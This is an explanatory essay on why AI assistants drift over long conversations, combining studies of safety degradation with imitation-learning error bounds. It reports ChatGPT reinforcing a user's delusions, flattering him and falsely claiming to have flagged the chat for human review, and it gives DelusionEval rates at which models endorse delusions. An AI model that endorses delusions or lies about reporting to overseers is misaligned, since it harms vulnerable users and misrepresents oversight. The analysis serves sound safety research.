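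Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards. Most of these tests gave the model a window of about 30,000 characters rather than the whole session, which could have hidden a gradual rise, but tests with the full text showed the same pattern. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, caused a similar shift, so real coding work in general seems to change the model's manner, whatever happened in the particular session.

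A Claude model wrote the assistant's side of the main session, so models from the nine other organisations cannot have drifted because of their own mistakes. The drift could instead come from copying what they read.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main judge measured an average drift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5 across all sessions. When the researchers used judges from five model families, some measured an average drift in the opposite direction, and the combined estimate was only about 1 per cent of the scale. The judges did agree that some models drifted more than others.

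It is also debatable how much this kind of drift matters. A programmer may not mind an assistant that prefers Python, and the models still gave the usual answers when asked whether they were AIs. But the drift did cause some practical problems. In the main session, several models wrote replies at least ten times longer than normal when asked for a single command, and the Claude models often added text they had been told to leave out. Newer models often followed such strict formats well.

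### Safeguards in very long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages.

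The model's parameters stay fixed during a chat, but the behaviour that training produced degrades as the context gets longer. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not explain the cause, but it had access to far more long conversations than any outside researcher and had little to gain from admitting the problem.

Long conversations can go badly wrong, as Allan Brooks's did with ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), it ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but he was paranoid for about three weeks before another chatbot, Google Gemini, helped him break free.

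Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realized what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT claimed that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. When applied to the transcripts, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

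A case like this proves that a failure can happen and shows how serious it can be. It can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, such as false claims about reporting a conversation. It cannot show how common these failures are, because people don't hear about the uneventful conversations.

The Brooks case also doesn't show that length was the cause. ChatGPT might have made the same false claim about human review in the first turn of a new chat, in which case it had not drifted. Its flattery may also have made the conversation longer, since people tend to continue conversations they find exciting. Gemini's help doesn't settle the matter, because Gemini was a different model and had not written the earlier conversation. A fairer comparison would send Brooks's later messages to the same version of ChatGPT with and without the earlier history.

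OpenAI has since reported improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a further update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the updated model still failed. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

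### Replaying real conversations

Brooks later helped a research team find other people with similar experiences. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built with transcripts from 18 such people, which comes close to the comparison his case lacks. Stanford HAI calls the pattern in these conversations a delusional spiral, in which the chatbot amplifies the user's distorted beliefs.

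Moore and colleagues selected 589 stretches of conversation of up to 20 messages each. At every user message, the model under test read the real transcript up to that point and wrote a reply. Another model judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original transcript. The table gives the results for two of the 16 behaviours.

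| Source of the reply | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original transcripts | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

The columns use different sets of conversations, which the researchers chose because they contained the behaviour in question. In the first two rows, GPT-4o endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again, although it had written most of the original replies. One transcript is therefore a poor guide to how a model usually behaves. The researchers' selection helps to explain the drop, because a collection of the worst conversations will contain many unusually bad replies, and a second attempt will tend to be milder. Moore and colleagues also point out that the original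 chatbots may have had system prompts or memories of other chats that the test left out.

To test the effect of length, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation preceding each stretch. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of cases with no added messages and in 41.1 per cent with 350 added messages. It also endorsed or encouraged delusional ideas more often and discouraged violence less often.

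The two self-harm rates come from partly different sets of cases, because only stretches from late in a long conversation have 350 earlier messages to add. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis on a constant set of cases for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

Added history also contains more examples of bad replies, which the model might copy. To allow for this, the researchers fitted an equation to the results:

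y = α + β₁(N / 100) + β₂(p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of earlier assistant replies that show the same behaviour. The constant α is a baseline and ε is the remaining error. If longer histories did harm only because a larger share of their replies were bad, β₁ should be about zero.

For every 100 added messages, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and signs of a close personal relationship with the user rose by about 6, while replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4. Adding messages had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping the user to do harm.

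This control is useful but incomplete, because it holds constant the share of bad replies but not their number. If one reply in five endorses a delusion, a history of ten replies contains two that do, and a history of a hundred contains twenty. The longer history might do more damage for that reason alone. It also contains more of the user's delusional messages. Adding 350 messages of ordinary conversation, or of filler like that in *ContextEcho*, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

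GPT-5.4's failures rose even though the researchers kept none of its own replies in the context. Most of the replies there came from GPT-4o. A long, troubled conversation can therefore weaken a model's safeguards even when the model has made no earlier mistakes in it. In real use, the model's own replies would stay in the context and could make the decline worse or milder, depending on whether they were less or more careful than GPT-4o's.

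## Where does the quadratic bound on imitation errors come from?

A program can predict an expert's actions very accurately on recordings and still fail when it has to act for itself. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives an example from a racing video game. A simple learner trained on screenshots paired with a human player's steering. Its errors on new recorded images were close to its errors on the training images, so it had succeeded by the usual standards of machine learning. But when it drove the car, it failed three or four times a lap, and more recordings of the human did not solve the problem. Its steering errors took the car away from the middle of the road, which is the distribution shift that Pomerleau had prepared ALVINN for.

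Ross and Bagnell worked out how much damage this process can do.

### From one mistake to T²ε

Suppose a task has T steps, which may be tokens or turns, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In a conversation, a wrong reply could have a cost of 1 and a good reply a cost of 0. The expert's policy π* has an expected total cost of J(π*), and the learner's policy π has an expected total cost of J(π).

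The learner's error rate, ε, comes from the expert's states. The expert performs the task, the learner predicts what the expert will do at each step, and ε is the average share of predictions that are wrong. A test on recordings measures exactly this. The bound then takes five steps to derive:

1. Let ε₁ be the chance that the learner's prediction is wrong at step 1, ε₂ the chance at step 2, and so on. Their average is ε, so they add up to Tε.
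2. Now let the learner act. Until its first mistake, it takes the same actions as the expert and reaches the same states, so it has no extra cost.
3. The chance that it has made at least one mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.
4. After a mistake, the learner may be in a situation that the recordings never showed, and ε gives no information about how it behaves there. In the worst case, the mistake and every later step cost 1, where the expert would have paid nothing.
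5. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which is at most Tε. Over T steps, the total is at most T times Tε.

This gives the bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. The derivation does not require mistakes to be independent, since step 3 holds however they are related. It assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, which is rarely true of people writing replies. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a bound of the same order holds for a variable expert if ε measures the difference between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities.

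They also give a simpler calculation for a learner that errs with the same probability ε at every step and gets everything wrong after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs T − t + 1 steps. The expected cost is the sum over all the steps at which it could happen:

εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

With ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 368 for a task of 1,000. That is about 75 times as many mistakes for a task ten times as long. Quadratic growth would make it nearly 100 times as many, but growth slows because the number of mistakes can't exceed the number of steps, T. The bound T²ε reaches T when T = 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps here, so for longer tasks it is still true but no longer useful.

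### Problems that reach the bound

At T = 100, the bound on the cost is 10, about twice the 4.9 in the example. The cost reaches 10 only if the mistakes come at the start. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper in which the learner's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. The learner fails at all T steps with probability εT, and otherwise does as well as the expert.

Suppose a journey of 100 steps, with one decision at each, begins at a fork where the left road goes to the destination and the right one is a motorway with no exits. A learner has a 10 per cent chance of taking the wrong road but copies every later decision perfectly. Its average error rate is only 0.1 per cent, but the expected number of steps on the wrong road is 10 per cent of 100, or 10. If the journey has 200 steps and the average error rate is the same, the chance of a mistake at the fork is 20 per cent and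 the expected number of steps on the wrong road is 40, four times as many.

A bound is tight when an example like this one reaches it. No smaller bound can then hold for all problems under the same assumptions, though most problems may still have smaller errors.

In the fork example, the error rate doesn't rise during the journey, because the learner is as likely to be on the wrong road at step 2 as at step 90. The quadratic growth appears only when we compare journeys of different lengths. Similarly, an assistant that misunderstands the first message and never recovers could give very many wrong replies without drifting, because it was just as wrong at turn 1.

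The 2010 example also takes the learner's error rate as given, whether or not the learner would learn to avoid those mistakes. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would make no mistakes in that example after seeing a single demonstration. They construct harder problems in which quadratic growth does occur.

Another example is closer to writing text. Ross and colleagues credit it to Kääriäinen (2006), who studied a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Suppose the correct sequence alternates between A and B. If the learner always sees the correct previous letter, it is wrong with probability ε. If it has to read its own output, one slip puts it out of step, and it stays out of step until a second slip happens to put it right. The chance that letter t is wrong is

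(1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2

The probability that a given letter is wrong rises by about ε per letter at first and levels off at one half. With ε = 0.001, the learner gets about 4.7 letters wrong on average in a sequence of 100 and 284 in a sequence of 1,000. Nearly all of these wrong letters follow correctly from the letter before, so a test that always supplied the correct previous letter would find very few errors.

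### Mistakes that an expert could repair

Recoverability measures how little harm a single wrong action does if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For example, a driver who takes a wrong turn usually loses only a few minutes, because most roads have exits. Ross and colleagues write u for the largest extra cost that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over straight afterwards.

For example, an assistant might use the wrong rent in a household budget. An expert who took over at the next turn would correct the figure, so the mistake would spoil one reply and u would be 1. If the assistant deleted the only copy of the user's accounts, even an expert might be unable to help, and the mistake could spoil every remaining reply.

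The second bound uses u and a different error rate, ε′, which is how often the learner departs from the expert in the states that the learner itself reaches:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′

To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues imagine the same task being performed repeatedly. The first time, the expert takes every step. The second time, the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest. The third time, the learner takes the first two steps, and so on until the learner takes every step.

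Consecutive performances differ only in who takes one step. If the learner chooses the expert's action at that step, the cost stays the same. If it chooses a different action, the cost rises by at most u, because the expert takes over right after. The probability of a different action, averaged over the steps, is ε′, so the T differences in expected cost add up to at most uTε′.

With recovery, the bound on the expected extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. If u is 1 and ε′ is 0.001, the expected extra cost is at most 0.1 for 100 steps and 1 for 1,000 steps, compared with 4.9 and 368 without recovery.

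A small u means that the expert can recover easily from a mistake, but this helps only if the learner has acquired the same ability. In the racing game, a human could probably steer a straying car back to the middle within moments, so u may be small. The learner has not been trained to do this, however, and its error rate off the middle of the road is high. In the 1,000-step calculation, a learner that goes wrong for 368 steps has an ε′ of 0.368, so the second bound is also 368 when u is 1. To teach the learner to recover, methods such as DAgger train it in the situations that its own actions produce.

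In Bagnell's account, the T in the quadratic bound can stand for the time it takes to recover from a mistake, rather than the total number of decisions. If the effects of a mistake always disappear within ten turns, a 500-turn conversation behaves more like fifty short tasks than one long one. A change of subject might end the effects, but the mistake usually remains in the context, where it could still influence the model.

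### What each case predicts for single turns

These totals imply different error rates at each step. From here on, each step is one turn. If the assistant never recovers from a mistake, turn t is wrong whenever the assistant has made a mistake by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. This is close to εt while it is small, so the error rate rises almost linearly at first, then flattens as it approaches 100 per cent. If each mistake affects only one turn, the error rate stays at ε.

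Real recovery could easily lie between these cases. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and a fixed chance of returning to the track at each step. If that chance is r, the probability of being off track at turn t is

(ε / (ε + r)) × (1 − (1 − ε − r)^t)

The table compares the three cases with ε = 0.001.

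| | No recovery | 10% chance of recovery each turn | Recovery after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at turn 10 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Error rate at turn 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Error rate at turn 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Expected wrong turns in 100 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected wrong turns in 1,000 | 368 | 9.8 | 1 |

If the assistant has even a modest chance of recovering, the error rate climbs for the first few dozen turns and then stays at about 1 per cent. An early rise followed by a plateau is therefore compatible with compounding error. A rise that continues for hundreds of turns would suggest that the assistant rarely recovers.

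The smooth curve for the case without recovery is an average over many conversations. In any one of them, the error rate jumps from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent at the first mistake. The hazard, the chance of a mistake at a given turn if there has been none before it, stays at 0.1 per cent throughout. Researchers who plotted only the average would see a gradual rise in the error rate that occurs in no single conversation. To detect the jump, they would have to compare turns that follow a mistake with turns that have no mistake before them.

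The same calculation gives implausible results if the steps are tokens. With an error rate of 0.001 per token, replies of 300 tokens and no recovery, 26 per cent of conversations would be off track by the end of the first reply and 95 per cent by the end of the tenth. So either very few wrong tokens do lasting damage, or models recover from most of them.

### LeCun's argument about whole answers

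The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a different argument about accumulating errors, which is easy to confuse with the quadratic bound. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explained that every token has some probability of taking the model outside the set of reasonable answers. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the formula from one of his slides. If e is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens, then

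P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct. Miranda calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens, or about every 700 tokens if the error rate is 0.1 per cent.

LeCun's formula gives the probability of making no mistakes, while the quadratic bound limits the total loss from mistakes. With an error rate of 0.001, a model has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake, whether or not it can recover from one. But the expected number of wrong steps is 1 if it recovers at once and 368 if it never does. The probability of making no mistakes falls exponentially even when the error rate is constant, so that fall is not evidence of drift.

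The formula also depends on assumptions that the quadratic bound doesn't need. LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states the argument more carefully, assuming that there is exactly one correct response and that the model is about equally likely to err at each token when all the earlier tokens are correct. The formula then follows without any assumption about what happens after the first error. But many questions in a conversation have more than one correct response.

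*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that the error rate is constant. It argues that most errors occur at a small number of key tokens, while the others become almost certain once the model has enough context. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1 per cent chance of error and the rest have none, the whole answer is correct 82 per cent of the time. If all 1,000 have that chance of error, the whole answer is correct 0.004 per cent of the time. The argument holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. That seems reasonable for an essay, but less so for a long calculation in which every line could contain an error.

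The most important objection for long conversations is that models can correct themselves. A comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that software can check the model's work and make the model go back when there is an error. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker can reject an invalid step so that the model tries another. Miranda proposes testing whether the formula or the two-state model better fits the success rates of such systems at different lengths.

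In the interview, Fridman asked whether a model might return to the truth, since its training data presumably contains a lot of it. LeCun said no, because training can cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts and a model may fail badly on the others. His reply is closer to imitation learning theory than the formula is, because it concerns unfamiliar situations.

Both arguments assume a model that predicts the next step well when all the earlier steps are correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that training doesn't always produce such a model. They trained models to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given goal, which requires choosing the right branch at the first step. The models chose a branch more or less at random. Because they failed at the first step, neither compounding nor drift can explain the failure.

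### An upper bound is not a forecast

The quadratic bound describes the worst case for a learner with a given error rate on the expert's states. The learner can do much better than this, and may even outperform the expert. If errors in a long conversation grow only in proportion to its length, the result is consistent with the theorem but far from the worst case.

Quadratic growth would not prove that errors were compounding either, because steadily harder questions could also produce it, even if no mistake affected a later reply. To explain drift by compounding, researchers need to know how the model behaves after a mistake, which ε does not measure.

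In text generation, exposure bias is the gap between training a model on other people's text and having it continue its own. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) puts the total error for a text of T tokens between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε in the worst case. Arora and colleagues measured this error for a small version of GPT-2 as it continued Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. The expert was a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on Wikipedia.

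Errors did accumulate in GPT-2, an old model, but its total error stayed far closer to linear growth than to the worst case, although Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic. When the model always chose the most likely next token, its total error was about 61 per cent higher than it would have been without accumulation. When it sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, the total was 39 per cent higher. At a length of 512 tokens, the upper bound would allow a total about 500 times the figure without accumulation. GPT-2's total was at most 1.7 times that figure under any of the methods Arora and colleagues compared, including one that searches through several continuations at once.

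## When do copying errors compound, and does a conversation meet the conditions?

The bound T²ε takes the learner's error rate as given. Foster and colleagues asked how much a learner loses after training on n complete demonstrations in the usual way. They found that under some conditions this loss does not depend on the length of the task. Other researchers have worked out what happens when those conditions fail.

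### Counting whole conversations instead of steps

The learner in their analysis trains with logarithmic loss, the usual objective of behaviour cloning. If the actions are tokens, this is next-token prediction. The log-probabilities of a text's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text, so a model trained to predict one token at a time also learns how likely each complete text is.

Foster and colleagues therefore measure the learner's error over whole sequences. They use the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's distribution P and the expert's distribution Q:

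D² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

The sum runs over every possible sequence x. D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. If an expert always writes the same reply and the learner writes it 90 per cent of the time, D² is 2(1 − √0.9), or about 0.10. With a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same state, D² is roughly the share of attempts in which the learner departs from the expert at least once.

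Let R be the largest total cost that a task can have. For a deterministic expert,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 4R·D²

The bound on expected extra cost does not contain the horizon T. Let q be the share of attempts in which the learner departs from the expert at least once. Each of those attempts adds at most R to the cost and the others add nothing, so the expected extra cost is at most Rq. The learner and the expert visit the same states until their first disagreement, so q is the same whichever of them is acting. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate q, and distribution shift does not increase it.

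Longer tasks don't make a bad policy harder to detect. Suppose a policy departs from the expert in 10 per cent of conversations. The chance that 100 demonstrations include none of those conversations is 0.9^100, about 1 in 38,000, whether each conversation has 10 turns or 1,000. The derivation of T²ε doesn't capture this independence from length because it starts from the average error per step and multiplies by T to bound the chance of a first mistake.

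A learner like this can still drift a little. The chance that it has departed from the expert by turn t rises with t but never exceeds q.

### How fast the error grows

The result depends on how errors are scored, whether the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and whether the expert is deterministic. The table gives the growth rates Foster and colleagues derive, without constants. In the table, d is the logarithm of the number of policies the learner can choose between. In the second row, that number is for a single step.

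| Expert | Learner's parameters | One score for the whole task | A cost at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared by all steps | d/n | Td/n |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | Td/n | T²d/n |
| Variable, worst case | Shared by all steps | √(d/n) | T√(d/n) |

A language model uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so the first and third rows apply to it. The single-score column applies when only the correctness of a final answer matters. The last column applies to a conversation in which every reply can be good or bad. The best case for a conversation is therefore Td/n, where the total number of bad replies grows in proportion to the length and the average rate per turn stays the same.

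These formulas are more useful for comparing lengths than for predicting error rates. A large model can represent so many policies that d is enormous, and the bounds may then be too loose to guarantee anything.

When the expert is variable, the quadratic term returns in the number of demonstrations needed. With a fixed set of demonstrations, the bound T√(d/n) still grows only in proportion to T. But to keep the total loss below a fixed amount, the number of demonstrations has to grow with T², rather than with T as it does for a deterministic expert.

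For example, suppose an expert sometimes opens a conversation with a joke and sometimes doesn't, and this choice determines how well every later turn goes. With 10,000 demonstrations, the learner will typically misjudge how often the expert jokes by about half a percentage point. That error affects all T turns. The learner never reaches an unfamiliar situation, so this is not compounding error, even though the quadratic term is the same. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this error in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do during training.

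The worst case requires single choices to have large effects. If no single action changes the expected total cost by more than a fixed amount when the expert takes over afterwards, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to T.

Foster and colleagues also tested the theory by training learners to control a simulated walking figure and to play an Atari game, in tasks lasting 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total was the same at every length, and found that longer tasks did not lead to noticeably larger losses.

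In their small language experiment, by contrast, the learner did worse on longer sequences when given the same number of demonstrations. They first trained a six-layer version of GPT-2 to complete sequences of three types of bracket, closing each bracket in the right order. They then trained the learner, a new copy of the same network, on the first network's output, and scored each sequence as valid or invalid.

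Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder, since a model has to track more open brackets. A rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with length. This fits the theory, because harder tasks need a larger set of policies and so a larger d, but many other things would have risen with length too. A conversation is probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because a late reply can depend on anything before it.

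Foster and colleagues expect that the accumulating errors seen in language models in practice may come from factors that make the data hard to fit, such as the network's design or the training procedure. They do not think next-token prediction has to cause these errors.

### When asking the expert doesn't help

Rajaraman and colleagues studied a learner that must learn the right action separately for every state at every step. They proved that in the worst case its loss is at least of order |S|T²/n, where |S| is the number of states. This bound matches the T²d/n in the table.

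In their example, most states are rare. Each rare state appears at a given step with probability 1/(n + 1), so the chance that none of n demonstrations includes it at that step is about 37 per cent. If the learner later reaches a state missing from the demonstrations, it has to guess. The expert's action leads to a new state, but any other action leads to a dead end, where the learner gets no reward for the rest of the task.

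Asking the expert for advice during training does not help here. Once the learner has reached the dead end, it can't learn anything useful about the other states from the expert's advice. It learns most by following the expert throughout, but it would learn just as much from recordings of the expert.

The example works only if nothing the learner finds out about one state helps with another, and every mistake is permanent. Both conditions are unusual in conversation. For instance, a language model that learns to answer one question about rent will usually be better at others.

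Rajaraman and colleagues also found that a learner can do better with advance knowledge of how the environment will respond to each action. Their method reduces T² to T^1.5 for a deterministic expert. When a language model writes a reply, each token's effect on the text is known exactly, but the user's response is not. The method also requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, which ordinary training does not attempt.

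### When the model cannot represent the expert

Foster and colleagues' main results assume that the expert's policy is among those the learner could choose. If it isn't, the model class is misspecified. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens then. They define an approximation factor C by

D²(trained model, expert) ≤ C × D²(best available model, expert) + sampling error

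The sampling error disappears as the number of demonstrations grows. With unlimited data, the trained model's squared distance from the expert is therefore at most C times that of the best available model. If C is 1, the trained model is as good as the best one available.

For next-token prediction with logarithmic loss, Rohatgi and colleagues show that C can grow in proportion to the length of the text. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert always knows the right next token, and training has to choose between two imperfect models:

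- Model A copies the expert perfectly in 99 per cent of conversations. In the other 1 per cent, it gives each correct token a probability of only one half.
- Model B gives the correct token a probability of 99.5 per cent everywhere.

Model A's average loss is 0.0069 per token and Model B's is 0.0050, so training selects B at every length. This does little harm in replies of 10 tokens, where B gets 95 per cent entirely right. At 1,000 tokens, B gets fewer than 1 per cent entirely right, while A still gets 99 per cent. B's squared distance from the expert is about 2.6 times A's at 10 tokens and 92 times A's at 1,000.

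Suppose the best model's squared distance from the expert is 0.0001, C equals T, and the task has a single score between 0 and 1. The bound on the lost score then grows with the square root of C. Ignoring constants, it is 0.1 at 100 tokens and 1 at 10,000 tokens, where it guarantees nothing because the score cannot fall by more than 1.

Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better training method could avoid this growth, and proved several limits:

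- A method that compares whole sequences can keep C constant at any length. But it has to search over pairs of policies, which makes it impractical for large models.
- If some available models give the expert's tokens probabilities close to zero, C can be infinite for ordinary next-token prediction. With two changes to the training method, C is roughly proportional to T.
- No method that adds up separate losses for each token can do better than this in the worst case.
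- For one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can make C grow much more slowly than some power of T, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

The limit on methods that add up losses is weaker than it sounds, because in the example that proves it, the best model's squared distance from the expert is only 2^−T, and the loss is negligible even after multiplying by T. The result for ordinary next-token prediction does not have this weakness. Rohatgi and colleagues also question whether their measure of misspecification suits language models, because even the best model may be far from the expert when distance is measured over whole sequences.

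### Steering angles and tokens

Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's error in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's recordings. This can happen even when the expert is deterministic and small disturbances would normally die away.

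In their proof, the learner's recordings fit two different systems, and the actions that keep one stable would destabilise the other. Whichever policy the learner chooses may therefore make its own small errors grow. An error that grows by 10 per cent at each step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a similar result in which the error can grow as 2^T.

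The bound T²ε still holds in these problems, but it is useless because ε is close to 1. Any mismatch counts as an error, and a learned steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. With tokens, a learner can match the expert exactly most of the time. Simchowitz and colleagues note that errors then compound at most polynomially in T, meaning no faster than some fixed power of T.

The activations inside a language model are continuous, and its persona can move gradually along a direction such as the Assistant Axis. But earlier turns can affect later ones only through the text in the context, which is made of discrete tokens. The exponential result for robots therefore does not show that errors in a conversation must grow exponentially.

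### Are the demonstrations as long as the conversations?

Language models share parameters across steps and choose between discrete tokens, both of which help keep copying errors from compounding. It is less clear whether their demonstrations are long enough. Foster and colleagues' guarantee applies to tasks of the same length as the demonstrations. If a model was trained on demonstrations of up to ten turns, the guarantee does not cover turn 60.

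Companies publish little about the length of their training conversations, so any answer for a particular assistant is a guess. If a company's examples had the same distribution of lengths as the real chats in WildChat, only about ten in 100,000 would be as long as the 100-turn tests in *Persistent Personas?*. Pretraining data includes books and other long documents, but probably few records of a good assistant at turn 100.

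A model may still do well on conversations longer than any it trained on, because it can apply what it learned from early turns to later ones. If it does badly, compounding error need not be the cause. The context at turn 60 would be unfamiliar because of its length, even if every earlier reply were perfect. This is one possible explanation for GPT-5.4's weaker safeguards in long conversations that it had not written.

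The theory also assumes that the environment responds in the same way during training and use. For an assistant, the environment is mainly the user. Example conversations may include few people who argue for hours or come to believe that the assistant is conscious, so even an assistant that copied its examples perfectly might not have learned how to respond to such users. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) treats imitation in a changed environment as a separate problem that the usual guarantees do not cover.

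### Is there a single expert?

Assistants learn from many writers, which does not by itself invalidate the theory. Mathematically, many writers can be treated as a single variable expert who picks one writer at the start of each document and stays with that writer until the end, so the less favourable row of the table applies.

With this kind of expert, even a perfect copy is more likely to make a mistake after it has already made one. Suppose 90 per cent of conversations come from careful writers, who get 1 per cent of answers wrong, and 10 per cent come from careless writers, who get 20 per cent wrong. The chance of a wrong first answer is 2.9 per cent. After one wrong answer, the writer is probably careless, so the chance that the next answer is also wrong rises to about 14 per cent.

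A model that copies these writers perfectly will show the same pattern. Its imitation error is zero, so none of the bounds apply to this effect. The effect also can't explain an average error rate that rises from turn to turn. Across all conversations, the error rate is 2.9 per cent at every turn, because the conversations that go better than average offset those that go worse.

Developers, though, want the assistant to behave like the careful writers, not to copy the whole crowd perfectly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analysed a simpler version of this problem, in which the recordings come from a good expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. The learner sees only the noisy recordings but has to match the good expert.

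They proved that the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with T once η is larger than about 1/T. This is partly because long recordings are almost never free of noise. If noise affects 1 per cent of steps, about 37 per cent of 100-step recordings are clean, but only about 1 in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps is. This problem doesn't arise in the case Foster and colleagues studied, where the learner only has to match the policy that produced the recordings.

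Real writers' mistakes are not independent noise, and developers can filter their data. Nobody outside the developers' companies knows how many mistakes remain in their fine-tuning conversations, so any estimate of the size of this effect in a finished assistant is a guess.

### Can the model represent the expert?

A language model probably cannot represent its expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues give two reasons: a model of limited size may be unable to capture the distribution of all text on the internet, and developers often train a small model to copy a more powerful one. How far a particular assistant falls short is unknown, because measuring it would require finding the best possible setting of the model's parameters.

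The expert may also have information that the model lacks. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated walking robots. The expert had the robot's exact state, while the learner usually received only the last three images. Their bound on the learner's loss adds a term for every step at which the observations leave the state uncertain, and more demonstrations can't remove that uncertainty. When the researchers added random noise to the robots' movements, copying the expert became less competitive with reinforcement learning.

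Similarly, a doctor who writes an example reply may draw on years of clinical experience that the text doesn't include. The model might learn to write with the doctor's confidence without having the knowledge behind it. This is plausible, but the robot experiments can't show how much it contributes to drift in conversations.

If misspecification were the main cause of drift, larger models should usually degrade less over a conversation, because they can represent more policies. Larger models did keep to their assigned characters better in *Persistent Personas?*, but in Laban and Hayashi's experiment, models that did better on single-message tasks degraded about as much as weaker ones when instructions arrived in pieces. Neither study is a clean test of the prediction, since the models also differed in their training.

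### Can a later turn repair an earlier one?

In most conversations the assistant can correct an error, as with the wrong rent in the household budget. Some errors are permanent, such as wrong medical advice that the user follows straight away. But it is much easier to recover from an error in an ordinary conversation than from the dead end in Rajaraman and colleagues' example, so the quadratic worst case probably does not apply.

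An assistant may not make these repairs, because recordings of excellent replies would contain few corrections to learn from. Pomerleau had the same problem with recordings of a good driver. Pretraining text does include people correcting themselves, which may help, but we can't tell from the theory how much.

### What changes after reinforcement learning?

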